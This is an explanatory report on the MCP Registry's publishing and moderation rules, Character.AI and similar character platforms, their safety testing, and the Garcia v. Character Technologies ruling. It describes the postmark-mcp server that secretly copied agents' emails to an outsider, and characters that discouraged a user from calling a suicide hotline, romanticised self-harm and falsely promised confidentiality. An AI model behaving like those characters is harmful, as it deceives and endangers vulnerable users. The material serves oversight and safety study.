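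Model Context Protocol (2025) announced the registry as a preview on 8 September 2025. A 30 November 2026 copy of the project's authentication guide still carries the "in preview" warning, and the Model Context Protocol working group's April 2026 charter sets no date for a finished version. The project doesn't date most of its documentation, so the rules below are those it displayed in early December 2026.

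A registry entry contains little. In an example from Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, the entry for a weather server links "weather v1.2.0" to "weather-mcp" on npm, a public host for JavaScript software, where the server's code is stored. For a remote server, the entry gives a web address instead. The project doesn't intend host applications to read the registry directly. Other catalogues copy its data, add ratings, scans or their own selection, and republish it, so most users will find servers through those catalogues.

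The registry grew from 16,548 servers on 14 July 2026 to 24,135 on 22 August, a net gain of about 195 a day (Afsar, 2026, *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*).

### Publishing a server

Suppose Acme, the notes company, wants to list a version of its server that people can run on their own machines. It first uploads the code to npm, with a line giving the server's name in the registry. It then writes server.json, a file with the server's name, version, code location and a description of at most 100 characters.

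Next, Acme has to prove that it controls the name. There are three ways to do this:

| Method | What Acme does | Name it can use |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Logs in to its GitHub account | io.github.acme/notes |
| DNS | Adds a code to the public records that direct traffic for its domain | com.acme/notes |
| HTTP | Puts a file at a fixed address on its website | com.acme/notes |

Only an owner of a GitHub organisation can publish under a name that belongs to it. Ordinary membership used to be enough, so any member could overwrite the organisation's entries.

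Acme then runs a publishing command. The registry's software checks the format of server.json and compares the name in it with the name in the npm upload, which stops Acme from claiming somebody else's npm code as its own. If both checks pass, the registry lists the server and other programs can find it. Model Context Protocol does not describe any stage where a person looks at the server.

The ownership check has failed at least once. *CVE-2026-45781*, an entry in the public software vulnerability database OSV, describes a fault in the check for container images (ready-to-run bundles of software). When the site hosting an image was too busy to answer, the registry skipped the check and accepted the submission, so a publisher could attach their own name to an image they didn't control. OSV rates the fault as low severity, and the maintainers fixed it in version 1.7.9.

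Publishers can't edit a listed version or delete a server. To change anything, they have to publish a new version.

### What a verified name proves

A verified name shows who controlled the account or domain when the entry was added. This lets a careful user tell com.acme/notes from a stranger's io.github.stranger/acme-notes. But it isn't evidence that the software is safe, since a publisher can prove their identity and then upload a password stealer.

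It also does not show that the publisher's account is secure. The Model Context Protocol project warns that someone with the token an organisation uses to publish one server can overwrite every server under that organisation's GitHub name. If the organisation stores the token as an ordinary secret in a repository, anyone who can write to the repository can run code that accesses the token. The project recommends restricting the token to reviewed code and having a person approve each release, but it leaves publishers to set this up.

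For remote servers, the name proves even less, since the registry doesn't check that the publisher controls the server's web address. An entry named com.acme/notes could point to any machine, and several publishers can list the same address under different names. Model Context Protocol tells catalogues not to infer ownership or endorsement from a shared address. OpenAI's check is stronger because it covers the server's domain.

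### The postmark-mcp case

Companies use the Postmark service to send emails such as invoices and password resets. In September 2025, Postmark had an official MCP server on GitHub but had not published one on npm. Someone using the account "phanpak" copied Postmark's code and uploaded it to npm on 15 September under the same name, postmark-mcp.

The first 15 versions worked as intended. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added one line that BCC'd an outside address on every email the server sent. The emails still arrived, and neither the agent nor the recipient could see the extra copy. Koi, the company that later counted ClawHavoc's skills, noticed the change with its monitoring software and called this the first malicious MCP server found in real use.

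Koi reported the package to npm and contacted its developer, who didn't reply but deleted it from npm. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in the same vulnerability database, recorded version 1.0.16 as malicious on 26 September. Deleting the package prevented new installations, but existing ones kept copying emails until their owners removed them. Postmark said it had no involvement and advised users to uninstall the server, search their email logs and consider changing any passwords or keys they had sent by email.

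It is unclear how many people this affected. Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were using the server and that it was copying 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. Koi assumed that 20% of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, each by a separate organisation sending 10 to 50 emails a day. But The Hacker News (2025) reported 1,643 downloads in total, and one user or automated system can download the same software many times, so the number of victims could be far below 300 organisations. Koi also sells protection against this kind of attack, and its warning about tools that behave well "for months" doesn't fit a package that turned malicious two days after its first upload. Even a few affected organisations would matter, though, because the stolen emails also belonged to customers who had never heard of MCP.

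Koi, Postmark and The Hacker News say the server was on npm and don't mention a listing in the official registry, which had opened a week before the upload. The registry's checks would not have kept the server out, because the developer controlled the npm listing and presumably could have logged in to a GitHub account to publish under a truthful name like io.github.phanpak/postmark-mcp. The registry's terms (Model Context Protocol, 2025) prohibit false claims of affiliation, but somebody would have had to notice and report one. Identity verification might not have helped either, since according to Koi the developer used a real name and had a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects.

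### What the maintainers remove

*The MCP Registry Moderation Policy*, from Model Context Protocol, tells users of the registry's data to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". It lists both the content that the registry removes and the content that it leaves up.

| Removed | Left in the registry |
|---|---|
| Illegal content, including obscene content, copyright violations and hacking tools | Servers with security vulnerabilities |
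| Malware, whatever its author intended | Low-quality or buggy servers |
| Spam, such as one server submitted under many names | Servers that duplicate what others do |
| Servers that don't function | Adult content |

There is a reasonable case for tolerating vulnerabilities, because a registry that stores no code is badly placed to judge flaws in the servers it lists. But this puts users at risk if they take an official listing as a sign of quality. Even if researchers publish an easy way to steal files through a popular server and its author never fixes it, the maintainers have no reason under the policy to remove the entry, because the flaw counts as a vulnerability and not as malware.

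Afsar's results suggest that the maintainers aren't enforcing the ban on servers that don't function, which is the easiest rule to test. Afsar drew 400 servers at random from the 7,258 active entries that users install from npm and run locally, then tried to start each one once, without supplying passwords or making repairs.

| Outcome | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Started and answered correctly | 195 | 48.8% |
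| Failed to start or answer | 150 | 37.5% |
| Needed credentials | 53 | 13.3% |
| Code no longer available | 2 | 0.5% |

Some of the 150 might have worked on a second attempt, but if even half are dead, the registry contains well over a thousand npm servers that should be removed under its own policy. A maintainer could find many of these with a script. Since they are still listed, it is hard to be confident that the registry removes malware, which takes far more work to find.

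The servers that did start often lacked the safety labels that OpenAI's and Anthropic's applications use to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. Of the 194 that offered tools, 122 did not label any tool as read-only or destructive. The protocol makes these labels optional.

Staffing probably explains much of this. The project describes the registry as community-supported, and its April charter lists four active members of the working group. Spending five minutes on each of the 195 servers added every day would take one person more than 16 hours.

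### From report to removal

If someone discovers that a listed server is stealing files, Model Context Protocol's *Frequently Asked Questions* tells them to report it first to the site that hosts the code, such as npm, and then to open an issue on the registry's GitHub page with a title beginning "Abuse report:". If the maintainers agree, they change the entry's status to "deleted". Model Context Protocol's *Admin Operations* tells moderators to download an entry and edit it by hand. A publisher who thinks the maintainers made a mistake can appeal by opening another issue.

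The details of a "deleted" entry stay available to other programs, except in extreme cases such as an entry whose text is itself unlawful. This is sensible, because anyone running a catalogue that has already copied the entry needs to know that something is wrong with it, and could mistake a missing entry for a technical fault.

The catalogue still has to check the registry for changes. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Aggregators* says that catalogues are expected to copy the data at intervals, perhaps once an hour. It recommends that they keep each server's status up to date, but says only that they "may prefer" to remove deleted servers. If the maintainers marked the server as deleted at 10:05, a catalogue that copied the data hourly and had last done so at 10:00 would go on offering it until 11:00. Toolbase-AI's *MCP Subregistry*, software for running such a catalogue, copies the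 data daily, so the delay could be almost 24 hours. A catalogue that only downloads new entries and never rechecks old ones could offer the server indefinitely.

A member of the team behind NuGet, Microsoft's code library, raised this problem before the registry opened. In *Data replication model, and fast takedown of nasty servers*, a 2025 discussion on GitHub, they worried that a slow catalogue could delay an urgent removal, and said the registry and its catalogues would be "collectively responsible for keeping the ecosystem clean". A maintainer replied that npm and similar hosts were responsible for removing malicious code, since the registry didn't store code. The maintainer agreed that the registry needed some central way to handle removals, but said the project had no long-term staffing for it.

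There is a good argument for the maintainer's position when a server's code is on npm. If npm removes the code, nobody can install the server from there, whatever the catalogues display. If only the registry acts, anyone who has the installation command can still use it. But removal from npm doesn't work for remote servers, which have no code there. By Afsar's August count, 49.7% of the registry's servers were remote only, up from 42.6% in July. For those, the choices are to persuade the hosting company to shut down the machine or to get every catalogue to drop the listing.

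The "deleted" status, like a scanner's log, could later serve as evidence that a catalogue had been warned. Some evidence of what the server did may also survive in backups. Glama's *Backing up the MCP ecosystem* (2025) reports that 325 server repositories, about 3% of those in its catalogue, were deleted in ten months, and that Glama therefore decided to back up every open-source MCP project.

### Catalogues with their own checks

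The registry's maintainers rely on catalogues to check servers more deeply, and some catalogues do. GitHub's *How to find, install, and manage MCP servers* tells publishers to list their server in the official registry and then email GitHub to ask to be included in its own catalogue. GitHub can therefore reject a server before GitHub's users see it.

Docker's catalogue combines commit pinning, code audits and publisher trust levels, though none of these covers the code behind a remote server. Commit pinning ties a listing to one saved state of the source code, so later changes don't reach users until Docker updates the listing. An audit at that point would have had a fair chance of catching postmark-mcp, because a reviewer comparing versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.16 would have seen one new line containing a stranger's email address. Trust levels show users whether a server comes from a publisher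 Docker has reason to trust.

Catalogues can also make security worse. *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Li and Gao, 2025) examined 67,057 servers in six catalogues in mid-2025, before the official registry opened. It found a lack of vetting and reported that one catalogue, mcp.so, could leak server owners' access tokens, which would let an attacker insert malicious content into an honest publisher's server.

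### How often listed servers change

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) is the largest study of the official registry so far. Kraishan downloaded all 21,643 entries and their 72,606 version records in August 2026. Afsar's higher count may come from later in the month, since the registry was adding about 195 servers a day. Kraishan could get source code for 14,353 of the servers and searched it for 31 patterns associated with security problems.

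The scanner flagged 11.14% of these servers for at least one high-severity problem. Kraishan, working alone, checked 294 of the scanner's findings by hand and judged only 56% of them correct. Accuracy ranged from 17% for code that might let an attacker run commands to 93% for software that didn't specify which version of another program it needed. Correcting for these errors lowers the high-severity figure to about 7.6%, or roughly 1,090 servers. Most of these servers accepted requests over a network without checking who sent them. The moderation policy allows vulnerabilities like these. A server's GitHub stars didn't reliably indicate whether it had problems.

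Kraishan also compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had more than one. Just over half had changed their description, their code listing or their remote address. 40.6% had at least one silent change, in which the description or destination changed but the server's identifiers didn't. Many of these will have been harmless rewrites. The 370 servers (4.2%) that moved their remote address to a different host are more worrying, because a user who trusted the name could end up sending data to a different machine. Some had probably switched hosting companies. Kraishan didn't contact any of the servers, so nobody knows how many moves were malicious.

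Servers with silent changes had almost three times the odds of a high-severity finding, but the changes didn't necessarily cause the problems. Large projects may release more versions, and they give a scanner more code to flag.

Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, found much less change. Over 89 days, only 8.6% of 19,099 servers rewrote their descriptions, and the most active 5% accounted for 61% of all changes. The two results are compatible because Kraishan looked only at servers with several versions, covered almost a year, and also counted changes to code listings and addresses. Bharti warns that catalogues will miss changes if they recheck only the servers that have changed often. The alternative is to tie each approval to the exact text reviewed and to recheck the whole registry periodically.

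Neither study covers changes to a server's tools, which are the changes that matter most to an agent. The registry doesn't record what tools a server has, so none of the 72,606 version records contains a tool's name or description. A catalogue would need something like OpenAI's daily scan to detect new or altered tools.

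## Character.AI and other platforms for user-made characters

Unlike the maintainers of the MCP Registry, Character.AI can inspect every character it lists and users' conversations with them. It has still struggled to keep out characters that break its rules, and some of the worst conversations were with characters whose profiles looked harmless or even helpful.

Character.AI is about to sell its platform. It filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026, citing "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" (*An Update on Character.ai*, 2026). On 2 December, it named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder, at over $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The sale includes adult users' accounts, characters and chat histories, but no under-18 accounts. A court hearing is due on 7 and 8 December. The buyer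 has promised to maintain existing safety standards, but it could change the rules described here.

### Who writes what

According to *How Does Character.AI Work?*, a guide by the software company Serokell, a user makes a character by clicking "Create", entering a name, adding a picture, writing a greeting, and choosing whether to keep the character private or open it to everyone. Lee and Joseph found that most creators add little else.

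Most of what outsiders know about Character.AI's part in user-made characters comes from *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, a 2026 report by eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. The report summarises answers from Character.AI and three smaller companies, covering July to September 2025. eSafety did not test whether the answers were true.

About a third of the models on Character.AI were its own. Another 52% were commercial models that had already had extra training for a particular use, and 15% were models that members of open online communities had adapted and shared. A user could therefore be talking to a stranger's character through a stranger's model. (These are shares of the number of models, so they don't show how many conversations each kind handled.)

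When a user sends a message, Character.AI checks it with lists of banned words and with classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories. A model then writes a reply, which another classifier checks. If this check blocks the reply, the user sees a pop-up about the rules. If the user's message contains certain terms related to suicide or self-harm, Character.AI directs the user to sources of help. The character's creator does not write the replies, the checks, the pop-up or the referrals to help.

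### The rules

Most of the rules below come from Character.AI's community guidelines. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that archives companies' policies, saved a copy on 11 May 2026 and found the same text on 21 October.

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Real people | No impersonating public figures or private individuals; no using a person's name or likeness "without permission or outside of permissible contexts" |
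| Sexual content | No pornography or nudity; no grooming or sexual exploitation of children |
| Suicide, self-harm and eating disorders | Users may discuss them with care, but may not promote, glorify or encourage them |
| Professional advice | Users may not seek or provide medical, legal, financial or tax advice |
| Copyrighted characters | Character.AI removes them when rights holders complain, and says it also looks for violations itself |
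| Users under 18 | No open-ended chat with characters since 25 November 2025 |

ConductAtlas' *Impersonation Prohibition* points out that the guidelines never define "permissible contexts". This makes the rule on real people hard to apply. For example, it is unclear whether a parody of a president needs the president's permission.

The rule on professional advice fits badly with how people use the site. Someone who opens a chat with the "Psychologist" character is likely to ask for something close to medical advice. If Character.AI enforced the rule strictly, it would have to remove one of its most popular characters. The rule also puts the duty on the user who asks, although the company's model gives the answer.

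### Filters, reports and moderators

Character.AI first checks a character before anyone else can see it. According to another ConductAtlas copy of its privacy policy, the company's tools "seek to block certain violating content before it can be posted". The company also told reporters that it uses "industry-standard and custom blocklists", according to TechRadar's *Why your favorite fictional AI friends are vanishing from Character.AI*. A blocklist can block a celebrity's name, but it is much less useful against an original character with an ordinary name and a bad purpose.

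After publication, users can report a character and are encouraged to give examples of what it did. Character.AI told eSafety how many reports it had confirmed as breaches of its terms worldwide between July and September 2025:

| Subject of report | Confirmed reports |
|---|---|
| Pornography | 3,164 |
| Child sexual exploitation and abuse | 1,527 |
| Self-harm | 642 |

That is about 58 reports a day. Several reports could concern the same character, and the figures leave out impersonation and copyright. Nobody can tell how strict Character.AI was without knowing how many reports it rejected.

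Character.AI had 37 people working on safety, including 16 moderators, 11 of them contractors. If it still had the 20 million monthly users it had a year earlier, that would be one moderator for every 1.25 million. eSafety considered this limited, though two of the other three companies had no dedicated safety staff.

eSafety also asked for the filters' error rates. Character.AI replied that its methods did not produce such a number, but the methods it listed included measuring "precision and recall". Precision is the share of a filter's flags that are right, and recall is the share of violations it catches, so the company seems to have had much of what eSafety wanted. Outsiders can at least test the scanners that inspect skills. They can't test Character.AI's filters separately from the rest of the service.

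Character.AI banned or suspended users when its model produced new child abuse material in response to their prompts, but took no action against users who asked for it but didn't get it. The community guidelines allow permanent bans and reports to the police and, according to ConductAtlas, don't describe a way to appeal.

### Characters imitating the dead

Futurism reported that in October 2024 the family of Jennifer Crecente, whose ex-boyfriend murdered her in 2006, discovered that somebody had used her name and likeness for a Character.AI chatbot. The Verge's *The problem with custom AI chatbots* (2024), which summarises a Wired report on the case, notes that Character.AI could take a week to investigate and remove a character that broke its terms. That delay can distress a family, but experts told Wired that it might not be enough to establish a legal harm.

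Soon afterwards, BBC's *'Sickening' Molly Russell chatbots found on Character.ai* reported on characters imitating two British teenagers, Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey. Molly took her own life at 14 after viewing suicide material online, and two teenagers murdered Brianna, who was 16, in 2023. Character.AI removed both characters once it learned of them, according to Digital Watch's *AI chatbots mimicking deceased teens spark outrage*.

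Fortune (2025) reported in March that Character.AI had hosted chatbots imitating Sewell Setzer III, the 14-year-old whose mother had sued the company five months earlier over his death. No blocklist can include every murder victim, but the company already knew Setzer's name from the lawsuit and could have added it in minutes.

It is unclear how long any of these characters had been up. Relatives and journalists seem to have found them before Character.AI's moderators did, which would make sense if moderation depends on reports. A user who enjoys talking to an imitation of a dead girl won't report it, and her family may not know it exists.

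### Suicide-themed characters and therapists

Character.AI announced better protections against suicide and self-harm content in October 2024, in response to the Setzer lawsuit. A week later, Futurism found dozens of characters that invited users to role-play suicidal thoughts. Harrison Dupré (2026) revisits that investigation in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*. Many of the profiles advertised skill in "suicide prevention", but the conversations romanticised suicide. When the journalists told a character called "Angel to Dead" that they wanted help from humans, it replied as if offended and discouraged them from contacting a suicide hotline.

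In another test, Futurism used an account with a stated age of 14. One character's profile offered support to people struggling with self-harm, but in conversation the character began a graphic scene of injuring itself.

A moderator who read only these profiles might well have approved them. Banning every character that mentions suicide would remove some harmless ones and some that people find comforting, and would still miss characters whose profiles don't mention it.

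Therapist characters pose a similar problem. Testers for the Consumer Federation of America's *No license required* (2026) held an open-ended conversation with each of five of the most-used generic "therapist" or "psychiatrist" characters. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes one such character's promise, made in testing by the Federation and another consumer group: "Anything you share here stays just between you and me."

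This was false. Character.AI had told eSafety that it used people's conversations to train its models further, and it is now selling the chat histories along with the platform. The character's creator need not have written anything about privacy, because a model playing a therapist is likely to say what real therapists say, including promises of confidentiality.

### Disney's letter

In September 2025, Disney demanded that Character.AI stop using its characters. MLex's *Disney sends cease and desist letter to Character.AI* (2025) is dated 18 September, but Axios' *Scoop* (2025), published on 30 September, placed the letter in the previous week. Disney objected both to the copying and to how the copied characters behaved. It cited research by the campaign groups ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative that had found Character.AI chatbots engaging in "grooming and sexual exploitation".

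Character.AI removed the characters Disney had complained about, according to TheWrap's *Disney Hits Character.AI With Cease-and-Desist Over Unauthorized Character Use*. But according to a Synnistry blog post, *What Disney’s Cease and Desist Means for Character.AI*, only some were gone. Elsa, Darth Vader and Mickey Mouse had been removed, while Hannah Montana and Percy Jackson were still available in early October. It is unclear how long the removed characters had been available, but people copied characters openly. Serokell's guide to making a character, for example, uses Marty, the zebra from the film *Madagascar*.

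Character.AI had also deleted many characters from other films, books and series on copyright grounds. *Character.AI Confirms Mass Deletion of Fandom Characters, Says They're Not Coming Back* reports that Harrison Dupré asked the company whether rights holders had requested the deletions, and it didn't say.

The largest removals on record seem to have been for copyright violations, probably because these are easy to identify and copyright owners have lawyers to pursue them. A moderator can tell from the name and profile that a character called Elsa who lives in an ice palace is Disney's, but not whether a character will encourage a child to hide an injury.

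Disney has since won part of Character.AI's bankruptcy auction. If the court approves, Disney will pay $20 million for a package that includes a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property.

### The end of open-ended chat for under-18s

Character.AI first tried to make chat safer for teenagers by limiting which characters they could use. Harrison Dupré found in *Character.AI Restricts Minors from Interacting With Bots Based on Real People* that under-18s could no longer access many popular characters based on celebrities or well-known fiction. By mid-2025, teenagers also had a separate model with stricter filters and a notification after an hour's use.

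On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s. The company gave questions from regulators as one reason, Fortune (2025) reported. The change took effect on 25 November, according to eSafety, but a later eSafety report dates the end of chat for Australian teenagers to early 2026. Under-18s can still watch videos and play scenes and stories. In a story, the user makes decisions that affect a guided plot, according to Hwb, the Welsh government's education site.

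This was a much bigger step than removing characters. Character.AI stopped trying to find a set of characters that were safe for teenagers and stopped letting them talk to any character, including those that had never broken a rule.

The restriction works only if the company knows who is under 18. From July to September 2025 it relied on app store ratings and the age users gave when they signed up, and *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) notes that users could easily give a false age. Character.AI told eSafety that it introduced age checks in Australia in early 2026. In the United States, *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026) reports 2.1 million accounts whose users had declared themselves under 18. That figure leaves out children who claimed to be adults. The promise not to transfer under-18 accounts to the buyer has the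 same weakness, since Character.AI can withhold only the accounts it has identified.

### Platforms with looser limits

JanitorAI had about 103 million visits a month when researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou) ranked such sites for a safety study. It lets some characters produce adult content, which Character.AI bans. Under its *Suicide And Self-harm* rules, a character may have suicidal thoughts or a history of suicide attempts if this serves the story, but the content must not glamorise suicide, describe methods or target a real person.

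This rule is more specific than Character.AI's, and probably more useful to writers of serious characters. It also requires more judgement from moderators, who have to decide what counts as a "legitimate storytelling purpose". JanitorAI's *Content Guidelines Glossary* lets them remove content for being vague or internally contradictory, and makes their decisions final.

Chub AI's controls were even looser. It told eSafety that it had no dedicated safety staff and did not filter its models' replies. Instead, it tried to choose models it believed were less likely to produce adult content. Its terms did not specifically forbid encouraging suicide or self-harm. All 47 of its confirmed reports in the three months concerned drawings that broke its rules on child sexual abuse material, and all came from trusted flaggers (organisations or people with recognised expertise).

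Australian users who searched for some of Chub AI's restricted characters saw the message "By law, some content is restricted in your country. Please use a VPN". A VPN can hide a user's country, so Chub AI was telling people how to get around its own restriction. Chub AI blocked Australia entirely from 1 October 2025.

A third company, Nomi, does not let users share their characters. Users therefore can't encounter a harmful character made by a stranger, but the model itself can still produce harmful output. Nomi had seven staff, none assigned solely to safety, and did not check every model's output for child abuse material, self-harm content or pornography.

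### A test of 16 platforms

*Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms* (2026), by the Guangzhou researchers Wei, Zhang and Tyson, is the broadest test of these sites. It covered 200 characters on each of 16 platforms: the 100 most popular and another 100 drawn at random from the platform's default listing. For each group of 100, the researchers divided 5,000 difficult questions from SALAD-Bench, a standard set covering 16 kinds of harm, among the characters, so each character answered 50. A model called MD-Judge then rated the answers as safe or unsafe.

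On average, 65.1% of the platforms' answers were unsafe, compared with 17.7% for ten general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that were asked the same questions. Joyland had the highest rate of unsafe answers, at about 80%, and LoveScape the lowest, at just under 39%. Character.AI's rate was the third-lowest of the platforms, lower than JanitorAI's and Chub AI's, but higher than that of every general-purpose model.

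The researchers picked questions that tend to produce unsafe answers, so these percentages don't describe ordinary use. The platforms' models were also playing characters while the general-purpose models were not, so the gap could come from weaker models, the role-play, or both. Some of the unsafe answers may have been what users wanted, since, as the researchers point out, fiction would be dull if every character were inoffensive.

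Popular characters had higher unsafe scores than randomly chosen ones on 13 of the 16 platforms. The difference was statistically significant on eight, including Character.AI. A platform that ranks characters by popularity may therefore be steering users towards less safe characters, and removing those characters would mean losing some of its most popular ones.

Wei and colleagues also trained a model to identify the less safe characters from features such as occupation, personality and relationship to the user, most of which came from the characters' profiles. It reached an F1 score of 0.81, so profiles can help predict which characters are less safe. A platform could use such a model to decide which characters its moderators should examine first.

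### Why approving a character does not settle what it will say

The researchers started a new chat for every question, but users often stay in the same chat for weeks. The character's text matters less as the chat grows.

Suppose a creator writes a 20-word greeting and nothing else. For the first reply, the model has the greeting, the user's message and whatever instructions the company adds. Each later message joins the text the model reads before it replies. After 300 messages of 50 words each, the conversation is 15,000 words long, and the creator wrote 20 of them. The user and the model have written the rest, and the model will tend to continue in the direction they have taken. (Models can read only a limited amount at once, so in a very long chat the oldest messages may drop out.)

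Even a rare failure becomes likely over a long conversation. If a character gave a harmful reply once in every 1,000 messages, a reviewer who tried 20 messages would have a 98% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Over 500 replies, the chance of at least one harmful reply is

1 − 0.999^500 = 39%.

This assumes the replies are independent, but a harmful reply stays in the conversation and can make the next one more likely. Harm therefore probably occurs in fewer conversations than independence would imply, but escalates further in each.

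*CompanionSafe* (2026) uses a test that suits this problem better. One model plays the character, another plays the user, and a third judges the whole dialogue by its least safe reply. The judge's instructions specify that "a later safe response does not cancel an earlier unsafe one".

*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) tested Character.AI over several turns, with nine simulated users in 25 scenarios. The researchers avoided characters with names like "Toxic Girlfriend" and chose two popular, neutral ones, "Boyfriend" and "Arranged Girlfriend". Nearly half of the replies were emotionally neutral and another 15% were caring. But among the replies that the researchers label SRM and that followed a user's expression of risky intent, 60.3% were harmful. This shows that serious failures can come from characters a reviewer would have had little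 reason to reject.

Character.AI's filters mostly checked one message at a time. Adults were directed to help if their own message contained a term from a set list, so a user who grew steadily more hopeless without using one of those terms might never have been directed to help. In 2025 the company told eSafety that it was developing sentiment analysis, which is meant to detect changes in a user's mood. Chai, another companion app, rejects the method as "a technically inappropriate tool for fiction storytelling". This is a reasonable objection, because a user who writes a tragic scene can look much like a user in despair. Chai instead uses classifiers designed to identify the user's intent.

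A character could also behave differently after passing its checks, even if its creator had not changed it, because Character.AI adjusted its models using past conversations, both the individual user's and all users' combined. eSafety warned that training on a user's own history can lead that user down a harmful path. Only Character.AI could notice these changes, because it chose the models and its filters checked each message.

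## Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Orlando, Florida, died by suicide on 28 February 2024 after about ten months of talking to chatbots on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. It was the first case in a US federal court to accuse an AI company of causing a user's death, according to Tech Justice Law's *A Teen in Love With a Chatbot Killed Himself* (2025). The case settled after one substantial ruling, so it left open who is responsible for what a character says to one user when another user created it.

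### What the family alleged

On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on the defendants' motion to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* At that stage a judge must assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decide only whether they could support a legal claim. No trial has tested the account that follows.

Sewell downloaded the app in April 2023, when app stores rated it suitable for children of 12. He talked to characters playing a teacher and a therapist, but mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, above all Daenerys Targaryen. Some of the conversations were sexual. He became withdrawn, left his basketball team and did worse at school. A therapist who didn't know about Character.AI diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and thought social media was the cause. In his last exchange with the Daenerys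 character, Sewell said he could come home to her, and the reply encouraged him. He died soon afterwards. (The order misprints the year as 2025.)

Garcia's complaint states that Sewell was too young to understand that Daenerys wasn't real. OODA Loop's *Can A.I. Be Blamed for a Teen's Suicide?* quotes a New York Times report that he did know. Whether he knew matters most to the claim that the company deceived him and less to the negligence claim, since a person can know that a character is artificial and still come to depend on it.

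### Who wrote Daenerys

Tubefilter (2024) calls the Daenerys chatbot "user-created" but doesn't name the user. Conway's order describes both default characters and custom ones that users make, without placing Daenerys in either group.

Sewell may even have written the character himself. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, Garcia (2025) gave a Senate subcommittee a brief in which her own lawyers wrote that he "created characters" that produced sexual exchanges and encouraged suicide, but the brief doesn't identify those characters. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, refers to Sewell's "customized" *Game of Thrones* version of the service, which fits either account. A user probably wrote the character, but nobody has established which user, and Garcia didn't sue the author.

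### The claims that survived

Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. She also sued Google and its parent company, Alphabet, but later dropped Alphabet from the suit. Judge Conway dismissed one claim and let the rest continue.

| Claim | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strict product liability | Continues in part | The app is a product where the complaint concerns its design |
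| Negligence | Continues | Releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control |
| Breach of a Florida law on simulated sexual acts online with under-16s | Continues | Neither side had properly argued whether text messages count |
| Failure to warn | Continues | Garcia alleged that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known the danger |
| Deceptive trade practices | Continues | Characters allegedly insisted that they were real people |
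| Unjust enrichment | Continues | The company received Sewell's subscription fees and data |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Dismissed | The alleged conduct was not outrageous enough in law, and was not directed at Garcia |

The founders separately objected that a Florida court had no power over them because they had no dealings with the state. Garcia replied that the company was merely their instrument. Conway gave Garcia 90 days to gather evidence on this, and Shazeer renewed the objection in August 2025.

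### Product or expression

Strict liability applies only to products. The legal text that Florida courts follow doesn't define "product", but it gives examples such as a car, a water heater and a chair. Courts have generally refused to treat ideas or words as products, including in suits that blamed *Dungeons & Dragons* books and violent video games for deaths.

Conway relied partly on a Florida trial court's decision about the taxi app Lyft. A Lyft driver had hit the plaintiff, who argued that the app's design distracted drivers. The trial court treated the app as a product because the complaint concerned how it worked, not the information it displayed. Conway applied the same distinction to Character.AI. Garcia could bring product liability claims over the lack of age checks, the lack of a way to report characters or exclude indecent content, and the programming that gave characters human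 mannerisms, but not over ideas or expressions within the app. Conway added that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects, so evidence about the conversations would still matter.

Goldman calls this distinction "illusory", because nobody can explain what is wrong with an app without discussing what it does. That seems too sweeping, since a jury could decide whether the company should have checked ages without judging any dialogue. The objection is much stronger for the mannerisms. When a character writes "Uhm", the company's design choice consists of words, so it is hard to fault the design without faulting the words.

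Goldman also argued that an app can't be defective for lacking age checks, because the First Amendment forbids the government from requiring them. The Supreme Court undercut that argument in June 2025, when it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites. Chatbot apps differ from pornographic websites, but there is no longer a blanket rule against requiring age checks.

Other courts have treated product liability claims differently. In the litigation over children's addiction to social media, a California state court dismissed the product liability claims but let a negligence claim continue, according to *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike* (2024). A federal court in California let product claims over particular features go ahead. A family with the same facts as Garcia's could therefore lose its product claim in another court but still have a negligence claim.

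### Google as a maker of parts

Google did not run Character.AI, but Garcia argued that Google was liable as the maker of a component, just as a tyre company can be for a car crash. In Florida, a component maker can be liable only if the component itself was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into the product and so made the product defective.

Conway held that Garcia's allegations about Google's role were enough for the case against Google to continue. According to the complaint, Character.AI's founders had first built the underlying model at Google, Google had contributed intellectual property, and the app could not have run without Google's specialised chips and cloud service. Conway said that using technology similar to Google's published research would not have been enough on its own.

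Conway also let Garcia argue that Google had aided and abetted the company. That claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing, so carelessness or recklessness is not enough. Google's staff had warned internally about LaMDA, an earlier chatbot model that the founders worked on, and Conway thought this could support an inference that Google knew Character.AI was defective. Goldman points out that the inference could have failed once Google produced evidence of what anyone did about those warnings.

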